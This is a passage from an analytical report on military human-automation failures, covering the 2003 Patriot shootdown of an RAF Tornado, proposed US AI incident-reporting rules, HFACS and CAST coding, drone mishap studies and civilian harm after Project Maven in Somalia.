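| Software version and settings | Which other units had the same weakness | Broad criteria for recognising missiles, not adapted to Iraq; no version given |
| Mode | Whether the crew had to approve the shot or could only stop it | "Autonomous", meaning without a data link |
| Recommendation shown | Whether the machine was wrong | Anti-radiation missile |
| Other evidence available | Whether a check could have exposed the error | No data link, and only a slow voice relay |
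| Evidence consulted | Whether the crew made that check | A request for an IFF reply, with no answer |
| Time to accept | Whether there was time for a check | About one minute, or less than ten seconds |
| Override | Whether the crew rejected the advice | None; the crew fired |

A coder who knew Patriot only slightly could easily get the mode field wrong. In McCarthy's account, "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a data link to its battalion, not that Patriot was in automatic mode. A coder who confused the two would record that the crew could only veto the shot, although the account says the crew launched the missile.

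Measuring time to accept requires two timestamps, one for when the label appeared and one for when the operator acted. If an inquiry measures from the first radar contact instead, the crew will seem to have had longer to think. The override field has to be filled in for every recommendation, including those nobody questioned, because the override rate is calculated as a share of all recommendations.

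### No American duty to report military AI incidents yet

As of early December 2026, US law does not require the armed forces to report AI incidents to a central repository. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, noted in June that no federal program comprehensively monitored such incidents. The ordinary mishap rules apply when an AI system contributes to an injury or damage, but they would not cover a chatbot's false report that someone caught before it caused harm.

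Parts of the annual US defence act for 2026, which is law, come close to requiring incident records. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* summarises a requirement to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028, which is different from recording each occasion when a system and its operator went wrong. According to Lawfare, other sections make intelligence agencies track the efficacy and safety of their AI and give Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons.

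The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's draft from May that would create such a record. The draft would direct the defence secretary to require "prompt reporting" of AI incidents and vulnerabilities to one official, who would standardise the reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The reporting program would need a way to obtain logs and information about the model, and Congress would get a yearly count of reports through 2031.

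MeriTalk reported that the bill the committee approved still included the proposal. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, materially degrades performance, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last part is valuable because it covers near misses, which would probably include the false report on the Chinese ship. But each part describes something the AI system does. If Maven displayed the Minab school's old database entry as its designers intended, a unit could argue that no AI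 incident had occurred. An officer's dismissal of a correct warning would also fall outside the definition, since the system had worked.

The draft may cover rule-based systems. It uses an existing legal definition of AI that includes machine-based systems that make recommendations for objectives set by people, and Patriot arguably fits it. But a unit that thinks of AI as machine learning might not report an incident with a rule-based system, so the program would need to name the older systems it covers.

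The draft emphasises reporting without punishment, and bars retaliation against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein's alert points out that this may protect contractors less than they hope. The same wording could worry operators who report their own mistakes, because it does not rule out punishment for the mistake itself. Commanders may also hesitate to report, because if the official decides that an incident needs a department-wide response, any fixes in the corrective plan must be in place before the system can stay in use. This safeguard is sensible, but it means that a unit that depends on the system could lose the use of it after reporting an incident.

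Two other parts of the draft would supply some of the missing fields. One calls for a registry of model versions on the department's shared AI platforms, which would help establish which model was running on a given day. The registry would not cover platforms that serve only a single weapon or mission. The other would make the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons and targeting software to require override mechanisms and records that auditors can trace.

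Three separate bills are less useful for studying teaming failures, with one exception. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, defines incidents mainly as theft, sabotage and dangerous model behaviour. But before approving AI for uses such as recommending targets for lethal operations, officials would have to ensure that the system's logs were good enough for an investigation. An investigator could find a teaming failure in those logs even if nobody had reported an incident.

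*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill on large AI contractors that Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed in October. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. A contractor may see that its model gave a false answer, but it is less likely to know whether an analyst checked the answer. The third bill, listed on FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026), went to a House committee on 31 August.

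### Public databases and their labels

Without an official repository, researchers often turn to public collections. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors build entries from published articles. Its entry on the Tornado shootdown, *Incident 444*, lists the US Air Force both as the organisation that deployed Patriot and as one of those harmed, along with the Royal Air Force and the two dead airmen.

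The battery belonged to the US Army, and the US Air Force lost nobody, yet the database entry names the Air Force. An Air Force general ran the air operations centre for the war, but McCarthy notes that this command had no direct control over the Patriot batteries at the camp in Kuwait. The three cited press articles open by mentioning an American battery, a US missile and American troops, so the error may have come from whoever wrote the summary rather than from the press. A researcher who sorted the database by service would count the incident as an Air Force failure, and might recommend retraining Air Force personnel instead of Army personnel.

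The entry and McCarthy both date the shootdown to 22 March, while other accounts date it to 23 March. McCarthy gives the time as 23:48. If that is Greenwich time, which military records often use, it was already the morning of 23 March in Kuwait. Someone who merged two collections by matching dates could count the shootdown twice.

A program also sorted the entry into risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), listing the main cause as "AI" and the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness". Those labels are defensible because Patriot did mislabel the aircraft. But the categories also include human-computer interaction, and the entry's first line describes people acting on a machine's recommendation. Anyone using the risk label to search for human-AI teaming failures would miss this case.

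Some entries also cover several accidents, so the number of entries is not a count of accidents. The database presents several Tesla Autopilot crashes as a single collection with 22 articles, and it groups close variants of an incident under the first one reported.

The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on automation even more. In *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict*, AI wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the event qualifies. Chinese companies had used AI to analyse satellite images and other open data, and published what they found about US forces. The monitor classifies this as an AI incident because it harmed American security. But the software seems to have done what its users wanted, and no operator misjudged it. The label is reasonable for tracking harmful uses of AI, but the case does not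 belong in a count of failures between operators and machines.

### HFACS: causes in four levels

Coding turns a narrative into categories that researchers can count. The US military's usual scheme for human causes is HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for naval aviation, drawing on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up. It has four levels:

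1. Unsafe acts are what the operator did, either in error or by knowingly breaking a rule.
2. Preconditions are the circumstances that made the act more likely, such as fatigue, a confusing display or a poor radio link.
3. Unsafe supervision covers the failures of immediate leaders, such as inadequate training or a badly planned mission.
4. Organisational influences come from higher up, and include budgets, culture and official procedures.

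The coder reads the report, decides which factors contributed, and assigns each a code. The Pentagon's version divides the levels into more than a hundred detailed codes, including one for complacency and another for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation. A teaming failure may not fit either code alone. If a misleading display led officers to stop checking, one coder might blame a complacent officer and another the display. Coders can record both codes, but a table that counts each one separately doesn't show that the display led to the complacency.

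### CAST: why each level of control failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who supervised McCarthy's thesis, developed CAST. It treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation is supposed to keep the level below it within safe limits and needs accurate information to do so. An accident often happens because someone's picture of the situation no longer matches reality, much like the operator's picture of the toy drone. CAST has nine steps, shown here with McCarthy's findings on the Tornado.

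1. Define the system and its hazards. A friendly aircraft was within range of a missile battery, the battery did not identify it as friendly, and the battery engaged it.
2. State the rules that should have prevented this. For example, crews need a second way to identify aircraft in case the first fails.
3. Map who controls whom. A joint headquarters in Qatar oversaw separate air and land commands, which in turn oversaw the RAF wing and the Patriot battalion.
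4. Set out the events in order.
5. Examine the equipment and the crews. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF requests, probably because of a power failure that its own crew could not see.
6. Move up the levels and ask why each one allowed the problem below it. The battalion let the battery operate with a single means of identification.
7. Examine communication across the whole system. Liaison staff linked the air and land commands, yet neither command seemed fully aware of what the other was doing.
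8. Look for drift towards danger. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and commanders chose to let the battery operate without it.
9. Make recommendations.

The next table shows the shootdown coded under both HFACS and CAST. The HFACS coding is an unofficial illustration based on the RAF board's findings, and the CAST coding follows McCarthy.

| Fact | HFACS | CAST |
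|---|---|---|
| The crew fired at a friendly aircraft | Unsafe act: decision error | The crew believed it was defending itself and that IFF would reveal any friend |
| The battery had no data link | Precondition: poor communication | The battalion allowed it to operate with one source of identification |
| Crews had learned to react fast and trust the system | Unsafe supervision: inadequate training | The battalion had not taught crews to identify targets without their usual links |
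| Patriot's criteria for missiles were too broad | Organisational influence: procedures | No policy narrowed them for Iraq, and the battalion did not send narrower ones by voice |
| The Tornado's IFF was silent | Equipment fault, with a precondition for the Tornado's crew | The wing tested one IFF mode on the ground, and nobody checked replies in flight |
| The aircraft descended near the battery | Organisational influence, in another organisation | The air command's approach procedures ignored where the Patriots were |

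Both columns contain much the same facts, but they would lead to different summaries. HFACS starts with the crew's decision, and a study of unsafe acts would count the Tornado as an operator error. In the CAST analysis, the crew acted sensibly on what it knew, and the main causes are the battalion's permission to operate with limited information and the poor coordination between two commands. CAST therefore fits the RAF board's view of the crew better and suggests changes beyond retraining one battery. HFACS is more useful for comparing hundreds of mishaps because it produces a set of codes rather than an argument.

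The causes an analysis identifies also depend on which organizations the analyst includes. McCarthy's map contains only wartime commands and units, and leaves out the company that built Patriot and the officials who tested it. It therefore has no level for the causes that Hawley traced to design and testing. CAST allows an analyst to include developers, and another analyst who did so could blame procurement for the same accident without contradicting any of McCarthy's facts.

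Some of McCarthy's findings are also weaker than their orderly presentation suggests. For example, the battery had not loaded the codes for IFF Mode 1, a simple unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used alongside the encrypted Mode 4. McCarthy treats this as a lost second check, but the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault was confined to Mode 4. If a power failure had disabled its whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

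McCarthy also recommends training crews to identify targets independently of the computer's label, but this crew had too little evidence and time for such training to help much. The RAF board did think the computer might have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. This supports the simpler lesson of delaying fire when the threat allows it, though waiting would be dangerous if the contact were a missile.

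### Whether two coders agree

If two trained people code the same report differently, a count of causes depends partly on who did the coding. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Percent agreement can hide disagreement between coders, especially when a code is rare, as most teaming failures are in general mishap files. Suppose two coders read 100 reports and each finds complacency in ten, but only four of those reports are the same. They agree on 88 of the 100 reports, but on only four of the 16 in which at least one of them found complacency. Two coders who each picked ten reports at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

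Studies differ widely in how consistently they find HFACS codes are applied. *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) tested the Australian military's version in an air traffic control unit. It found low agreement between different coders, and between the same coder's results months apart, for both detailed codes and broad categories. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) found acceptable reliability in most of the studies it reviewed. Wiegmann and Shappell devised HFACS, which is a reason for some caution. The difference could also reflect how much training the coders had and how detailed their reports were. A study that counts HFACS codes should therefore report agreement for its own coders and for each code it relies on.

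High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their codes are right. Two coders who read that a crew "failed to verify" a label may both choose complacency, although the investigator who wrote that phrase already knew the outcome. For the Tornado, they would also need to know that the battery had almost no way to verify the label. Agreement is harder to measure with CAST. McCarthy's analysis is the work of one person, and comparing it with a second would mean comparing two long arguments instead of two columns of codes.

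### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of narratives in the time a person needs for a few, which makes them attractive for coding old mishap files. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (Tikayat Ray et al., 2023) compared the human-factors issues ChatGPT identified in narratives from NASA's confidential reporting system for civil aviation with those safety analysts had recorded. ChatGPT's precision was 0.61, so about four in ten of the issues it identified were not on the analysts' list. It also tended to be conservative in attributing human-factors issues.

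That result comes from an early model, and current ones are much more capable. The model was also scored against the analysts' codes, and some of the extra issues it found may have been real ones that the analysts overlooked. *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that guiding newer models through the HFACS levels step by step improved their analysis of general aviation accidents. Civil accident narratives usually describe pilots and aircraft in fairly standard terms. A military report with deleted passages and local jargon is harder to analyze, as the two meanings of "autonomous" show.

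A better model would still have trouble coding facts that the narrative leaves out. If a report does not record whether the officer opened the second image, the correct code for that field is "not stated". A model or a person forced to choose between "checked" and "did not check" will have to guess. The machine-made label on Incident 444 has a similar weakness, because the entry's summary omits the fact that the battery had no data link.

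Before using a model to code a whole archive, researchers could have two people independently code a few hundred reports, then compare the model with each of them, code by code. The sample should include extra reports that mention automation, since a random sample might contain almost no teaming failures. If the model agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other, it can reasonably take over the first reading. The model should also quote the passage behind each code, so that a reviewer can check in seconds whether the report supports it. A reviewer who approves a thousand codes in an afternoon may start accepting them without checking, as an operator may with a machine's advice, so planted errors would be a useful test here too.

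## Studies that pool many incident reports

Williams (2004), a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gathered 328 military accident records, many of them very short, for *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*. The paper described accidents with three types of drone during transfers of control. Sixteen months later, a fourth type, a Predator B, crashed near Nogales after a similar transfer, in which its pilot moved control to a second console. The earlier transfers had gone wrong in different ways, so an investigator who saw only one could easily have treated it as a freak event.

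### Drones in three services

Two years later, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) used HFACS, which sorts human causes into four levels, to code 221 US military drone mishaps from fiscal years 1994 to 2003. According to Taranto's *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (2013), they found human factors in 60% of all the mishaps and 79% of the Air Force's. Air Force crews made more skill-based errors, such as mishandling a control, while Army crews broke rules more often. Unsafe acts tended to occur alongside poor equipment design and lapses of attention in the Air Force, and alongside weak organisational procedures and poor crew coordination in the Army.

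These differences may come as much from the aircraft as from the services, because each service flew its own types. Williams examined five of these types separately, judging their controls too different to analyze the types together.

| Drone | Accidents | With a human factor | How crews controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | A pilot beside the runway for take-off and landing, then knobs in a ground station |
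| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | A launcher, computer menus and an automatic landing system |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | An outside pilot for take-off and landing, then autopilot, knobs or a joystick |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | A joystick and pedals, with a view through a camera |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | A route programmed before the flight, including taxiing |

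The outside pilot of a Hunter or Pioneer drone flies it by eye, using a controller like a hobbyist's. When the drone is flying towards the pilot, steering left moves it to the pilot's right. Landing errors contributed to 7 of the 15 Hunter accidents that involved a human factor, and to 46 of the 68 such Pioneer accidents. The Shadow has no outside pilot, so it avoids this problem, but failures of its automatic landing system contributed to 6 of its 24 accidents.

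In several other cases, the crew did not know what state the machine was in. Someone on the ground switched off a Hunter's autopilot, and no display showed this to the pilot. In another case, a Shadow was damaged on landing, and its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The drone's broken antenna could not receive the command, so it stayed pending in the ground station. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow, the station sent the command to that aircraft, which crashed.

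The Navy's Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, crashed in 2000 in much the same way as the Watchkeeper did 14 years later. Damaged antennas indicated a height of 2 feet while it was hovering at 500 feet. When it received the command to land, it descended 2 feet, its computer registered a landing, and the engine shut down. All of these drones had rule-based controls.

Williams sorted the human-factors accidents by type of problem, such as alarms, displays or procedures, because HFACS had not shown which design features needed to change. An earlier HFACS study found human error in 18 of 56 Army accidents, most often poor decisions. A commander might improve training because of that result, but an engineer would not learn about the pending engine command from it.

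The percentages in the table are a poor basis for judging which service had the better crews. The Air Force supplied only its Class A mishaps, while the Navy's list covered a wider range. Williams also relied partly on personal judgement to classify the accidents and did not report testing whether a second coder would agree.

The rule for counting causes can change a study's result. An Air Force study, reported by FlightGlobal, blamed mechanical faults for 12 of 15 Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2003. Williams found a human factor in 8 of 12 Predator mishaps from December 1999 to December 2003, and the two sets must share many crashes. Williams counted every contributing factor, so an accident could be both mechanical and human, whereas the Air Force researchers wrote of the "primary cause". They attributed 12 of the 15 crashes from 2004 to 2006 to human factors and concluded that the main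 cause was shifting from hardware to people.

### Later drone studies

Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, looked for codes that tended to appear together instead of counting each one separately. They analysed the 48 crew-related cases among all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, and identified four recurring combinations of a crew error with earlier weaknesses. Two of these combinations accounted for 57% of the crew-related mishaps and were consistent with crews losing situation awareness by failing to perceive what was happening around them. Most of the mishaps stemmed from organisational factors and the technological environment, a category that includes displays and controls.

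This is better evidence about displays than a simple tally, but 48 mishaps is a small sample for a search through so many categories. Codes can also occur together because of what the coders believe. An investigator who thinks bad screens cause errors may look for a bad screen whenever a crew has made an error.

Taranto studied 149 Air Force mishaps with the Predator and the larger Reaper from fiscal years 2006 to 2011 to find out whether the type of aircraft affected human error. Crews flew both aircraft from the same kind of ground station. Investigators had assigned human-error codes to 88 of the mishaps (59%).

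About 54% of the Predator's mishaps happened en route and 35% during landing, while 68% of the Reaper's happened during landing. The types of human error were similar, however, except in one category about organisational climate. Taranto concluded that standards for human performance should depend on the ground station rather than the aircraft.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. Nobody in the study flew either aircraft from a different station, so the results cannot show how much changing the station would matter. Only 19 of the 88 mishaps involved the Reaper, too few to rule out a real difference between the aircraft.

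Taranto tested the coding, which is rare among these studies. Two specialists recoded 12 randomly chosen mishaps. They agreed perfectly with each other on which of the four HFACS levels applied, but only moderately with the original investigators (a kappa of 0.53). Taranto nevertheless used the investigators' codes for all 88 mishaps.

Navy data from the 2010s include many events that caused little or no damage. *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents* (Oncu and Yildiz, 2014) used Naval Safety Center summaries of 68 events between October 2010 and August 2014. Of these, 46 were hazards, meaning conditions that could cause harm, and only eight were Class A mishaps. Oncu and Yildiz classed 65% of the 287 causal factors listed in the summaries as human. This is a share of factors, not events, so it cannot be compared with the 60% that Tvaryanas, Thompson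 and Constable found.

The code for automation appeared only twice and the code for complacency six times, but searching for those two words alone could miss relevant cases. There were also 21 procedural errors, a category in which Oncu and Yildiz include errors involving automated systems, and six problems with instruments and feedback. Some of these may well have been failures between crews and automation, although the summaries do not show how many. The detailed tables add up to 234 human factors, but the overall total is 186, so the shares are approximate. Oncu and Yildiz recoded three cases themselves and concluded that different coders can interpret the same findings differently.

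In the most recent figures, the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17% in the three years before. Crews probably made more mistakes per flying hour, possibly from lack of practice. The rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled over the same period while flying hours fell, so the share due to human error probably didn't rise only because engines became more reliable.

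### Four kinds of evidence from airliners

This method is best developed in civil aviation, because researchers there can compare several kinds of records about the same rule-based automation. In 2013 a working group advising the FAA published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a study of how airline pilots use autopilots, autothrottles and flight-management computers. It drew on 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights.

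The accident reports supplied the most detail and showed which errors can end in disaster. In more than 60% of the accidents, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automatic controls. A typical mistake was failing to notice that the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected.

The same problems with the controls appeared in about 30% of the major incidents, in which crews came close to an accident but avoided it. The difference between these incidents and the accidents could mean that trouble with the controls often turns an incident into an accident, or only that investigators look harder for it after a crash.

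In voluntary reports, pilots described misreading modes and programming routes wrongly, mostly on flights that ended safely. Pilots who report to NASA's confidential system get some protection from penalties, so they have less reason to hide a mistake. But researchers cannot calculate an error rate from these reports, because an unknown number of mistakes go unreported.

On the observed flights, an observer sat in the cockpit and recorded errors, including those that the crew caught. Researchers could therefore calculate how often errors occurred and compare flights with errors to flights without them. The observations also helped show how often pilots dealt with faults and mistakes before these caused harm. However, an observer cannot see what a pilot believes, and pilots may take more care when someone is watching.

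The working group concluded that mode confusion and programming errors were still occurring, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to step in. Combining four sources makes this conclusion stronger than one drawn from any of them alone. For example, observers saw errors for themselves, so pilots' choices about what to report cannot explain those errors.

Armed forces already have mishap investigations and hazard reports, but the published drone studies include no equivalent of the observed flights. A military version would place observers in Patriot stations or targeting cells during ordinary shifts to record correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

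### Civilian casualties and air-defence failures

Studies of civilian casualties select incidents by the harm done, so many of the incidents involve little automation. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy, has analysed hundreds of incidents from Afghanistan and other wars, partly from classified records. He describes two main ways civilians are harmed: forces mistake them for fighters, or strike a valid target without realising that civilians are nearby. Software that recognises vehicles might help with the second problem by detecting a car that an analyst has overlooked. It would help less with the first if it cannot tell who is in the car.

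One of Lewis's studies compared air strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011. An engagement by a drone was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. Lewis had the number of engagements, which most pooled studies lack, but the data are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether drones flew harder missions. Another possible explanation is that drone crews had weaker training in avoiding civilian harm. The study therefore does not show that remote control itself causes more casualties.

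In a 2019 CNA report quoted by Brookings, Lewis also describes a friendly fire incident in which Patriot recommended firing at what proved to be the US Navy F/A-18, and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley's longer account mentions no such approval, only the order to make the launchers ready. Someone coding the incident would record automation bias from Lewis's sentence but mode confusion from Hawley's account.

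In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts surveyed 28 air-defence systems and compared the shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655, the two aircraft hit by Patriot missiles in 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. They argue that automation has gradually left operators with too little real control. They say operators need to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output.

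The argument fits the Tornado well, but the five shootdowns have less in common than Bode and Watts suggest. The crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data. Iranian investigators reported that the crew near Tehran misjudged the airliner's direction because it had not realigned its system after moving it, and that it fired without permission. Investigators established which type of missile hit the Malaysian airliner, but there is little public evidence of what the launcher's crew saw on its screens. The crews probably all misidentified an aircraft, but that does not establish that they trusted their machines too much. Bode and Watts also chose cases that ended in a shootdown, so they cannot show how often crews with equally little control made the right decision.

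Their point about scrutiny still applies to current rules. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now requires Patriot crews to use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so this rule alone would not have protected it.

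### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Maven's software used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone footage. The Intercept and Airwars published the investigation together in November. It takes the arrival date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and the strikes from Airwars' records. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

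| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from the increase in deaths per strike.

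The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this could be due to chance. If the true risk per strike had not changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in four.

The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Even without Maven, looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more harm per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

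The timing allows a partial test, because the looser rules were already in force for about nine months of the "before" period. If the share of harmful strikes rose during those months, the rules would be the better explanation, while a rise only after December would strengthen the case against Maven. But there were only 64 strikes over two years, so those months may include too few for a clear answer. If Maven was not in use in Yemen, strikes there might provide another comparison, because Trump also loosened the rules for parts of that country in 2017.

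Tempo is harder to separate from Maven, because one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster. Deaths from an extra strike are part of Maven's effect if Maven made the strike possible, but not if commanders would have ordered it anyway under the new rules. Comparing only deaths per strike would leave out the deaths from strikes that Maven made possible.

Reporting may have changed as well. Airwars' figures are minimums and depend on what witnesses, journalists and others make public. Amnesty International published an investigation of US strikes in Somalia in March 2019, during the "after" period, and such attention can reveal deaths that would otherwise go unrecorded. Extending the comparison to the present would be even harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes there this year, but that in 2025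 it stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments.

The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 strikes may have had nothing to do with Maven. Maven's accuracy in Somalia is also unknown. Manson reports that the first models detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, but they may have done better in Somalia because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of footage from there.

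The data are consistent with Shabibi's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They do not establish that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish from these data.

A single strike in Syria gives more direct evidence of how Maven could contribute to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If the survivor was right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly judged it a threat, a mistake that even perfectly accurate detection software would not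 have prevented.

### Patterns that recur

Problems with displays and controls recur most consistently across these studies. Williams found them in several types of drone, Tvaryanas and Thompson in the Predator, and the FAA's working group in airliners. Crews could not easily see which mode was active, which command was pending or whether the autopilot was on. Detailed investigations of the McCain collision and the Nogales crash found similar problems.

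Organisational causes also recur in the HFACS studies. Taranto found them in 77% of the Predator mishaps analysed. The coding scheme probably explains part of this, because it requires investigators to consider causes at levels of the organisation above the operator. The drone studies are also not independent of one another. A Predator that crashed in 2002 could appear in Williams's review, in the set of 221 mishaps and in the set of 95, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

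Misidentification appears in both Lewis's work and the air-defence cases. Both the airline study and Bode and Watts found over-reliance on automation, but the drone studies have few codes that would capture it. Williams, Taranto, and Oncu and Yildiz have no category for an operator rejecting correct advice, so the absence of this failure from their results is weak evidence that it is rare.

Some patterns appear in only one study. Only Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable found more rule-breaking among Army crews, and the tenfold difference between drones and crewed aircraft appears only in Lewis's Afghan data. The evidence for the rise in civilian harm after Maven's arrival also comes from one country and one set of records.

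| Study | Reports and period | Events | Coding | Main pattern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | US military drones, 1994–2003 | 221 | HFACS | Human factors in 60%, with differences between services | Services flew different aircraft |
| Williams | US military drones, 1986–2004 | 328 | Author's categories | Errors depend on each drone's controls | Brief records, uneven severity |
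| Tvaryanas and Thompson | Air Force Predators, 1997–2005 | 95 | HFACS, with linked codes | Crew errors follow design and organisational problems | Only 48 crew-related cases |
| Taranto | Air Force Predators and Reapers, 2006–2011 | 149 | HFACS | Similar human errors in both aircraft | No second type of ground station |
| Oncu and Yildiz | Navy drones, 2010–2014 | 68 | HFACS | Procedural errors and unclear guidance | Inconsistent totals, thin summaries |
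| FAA working group | Airliners, about 1996–2009 | 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 reports, over 9,000 flights | Several schemes | Mode errors and over-reliance persist | Civilian crews and tasks |
| Lewis | US operations, mainly Afghanistan | Hundreds | Causes of civilian harm | Misidentification and unseen civilians | Partly classified data |
| Bode and Watts | Air defence, 1988–2020 | 5 shootdowns | Qualitative comparison | Operators have too little real control | Only failures selected |
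| Shabibi | Strikes in Somalia, 2015–2019 | 217 | Counts before and after Maven | More strikes, and more harm per strike | Rules changed at nearly the same time |

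## What counts of incidents can and cannot prove

Few studies that pool incidents give a failure rate, but Hawley reports that 18% of Patriot engagements in 2003 were friendly fire. The Army asked for his study because of this rate. It is based on 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 2 of 11, it runs from about 2% to 52%. At the bottom of that range, two or more friendly shootdowns in 11 engagements would happen about one time in 40, and at the top, two or fewer would be just as unlikely. The war's 11 engagements are therefore too few to tell whether a system shoots down a friendly aircraft in one engagement out of 50 or one out of two.

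The calculation also assumes that the engagements were independent, but the workaround that commanders adopted after the first shootdown contributed to the second.

Three airmen were dead and the Army's own tests had already exposed the classification errors, so an inquiry was justified even without a precise rate of friendly fire. Showing that a remedy had worked would take far more engagements. Suppose Patriot units fired another 37 times in similar conditions without hitting a friendly aircraft, bringing the total to 48 engagements. If the remedy had changed nothing, the chance that both friendly shootdowns would fall among the first 11 would be just under 5%. A shorter clean record would be weak evidence of improvement.

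For a system with no recorded failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit. After n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

*Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Navy had no Class A or B accidents with its version of the Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, from the start of operations in fiscal year 2021 to the end of 2024. If its crews flew 20,000 hours in that time (an invented figure), the true rate could still be 15 per 100,000 hours. The Marine Corps averaged about 6 per 100,000 hours across all its aircraft from 2013 to 2018, according to the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the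 United States* (2020).

A targeting tool would need 30,000 correct labels in a row to show that its error rate was below 1 in 10,000, and someone would have to check them all.

### The missing denominator

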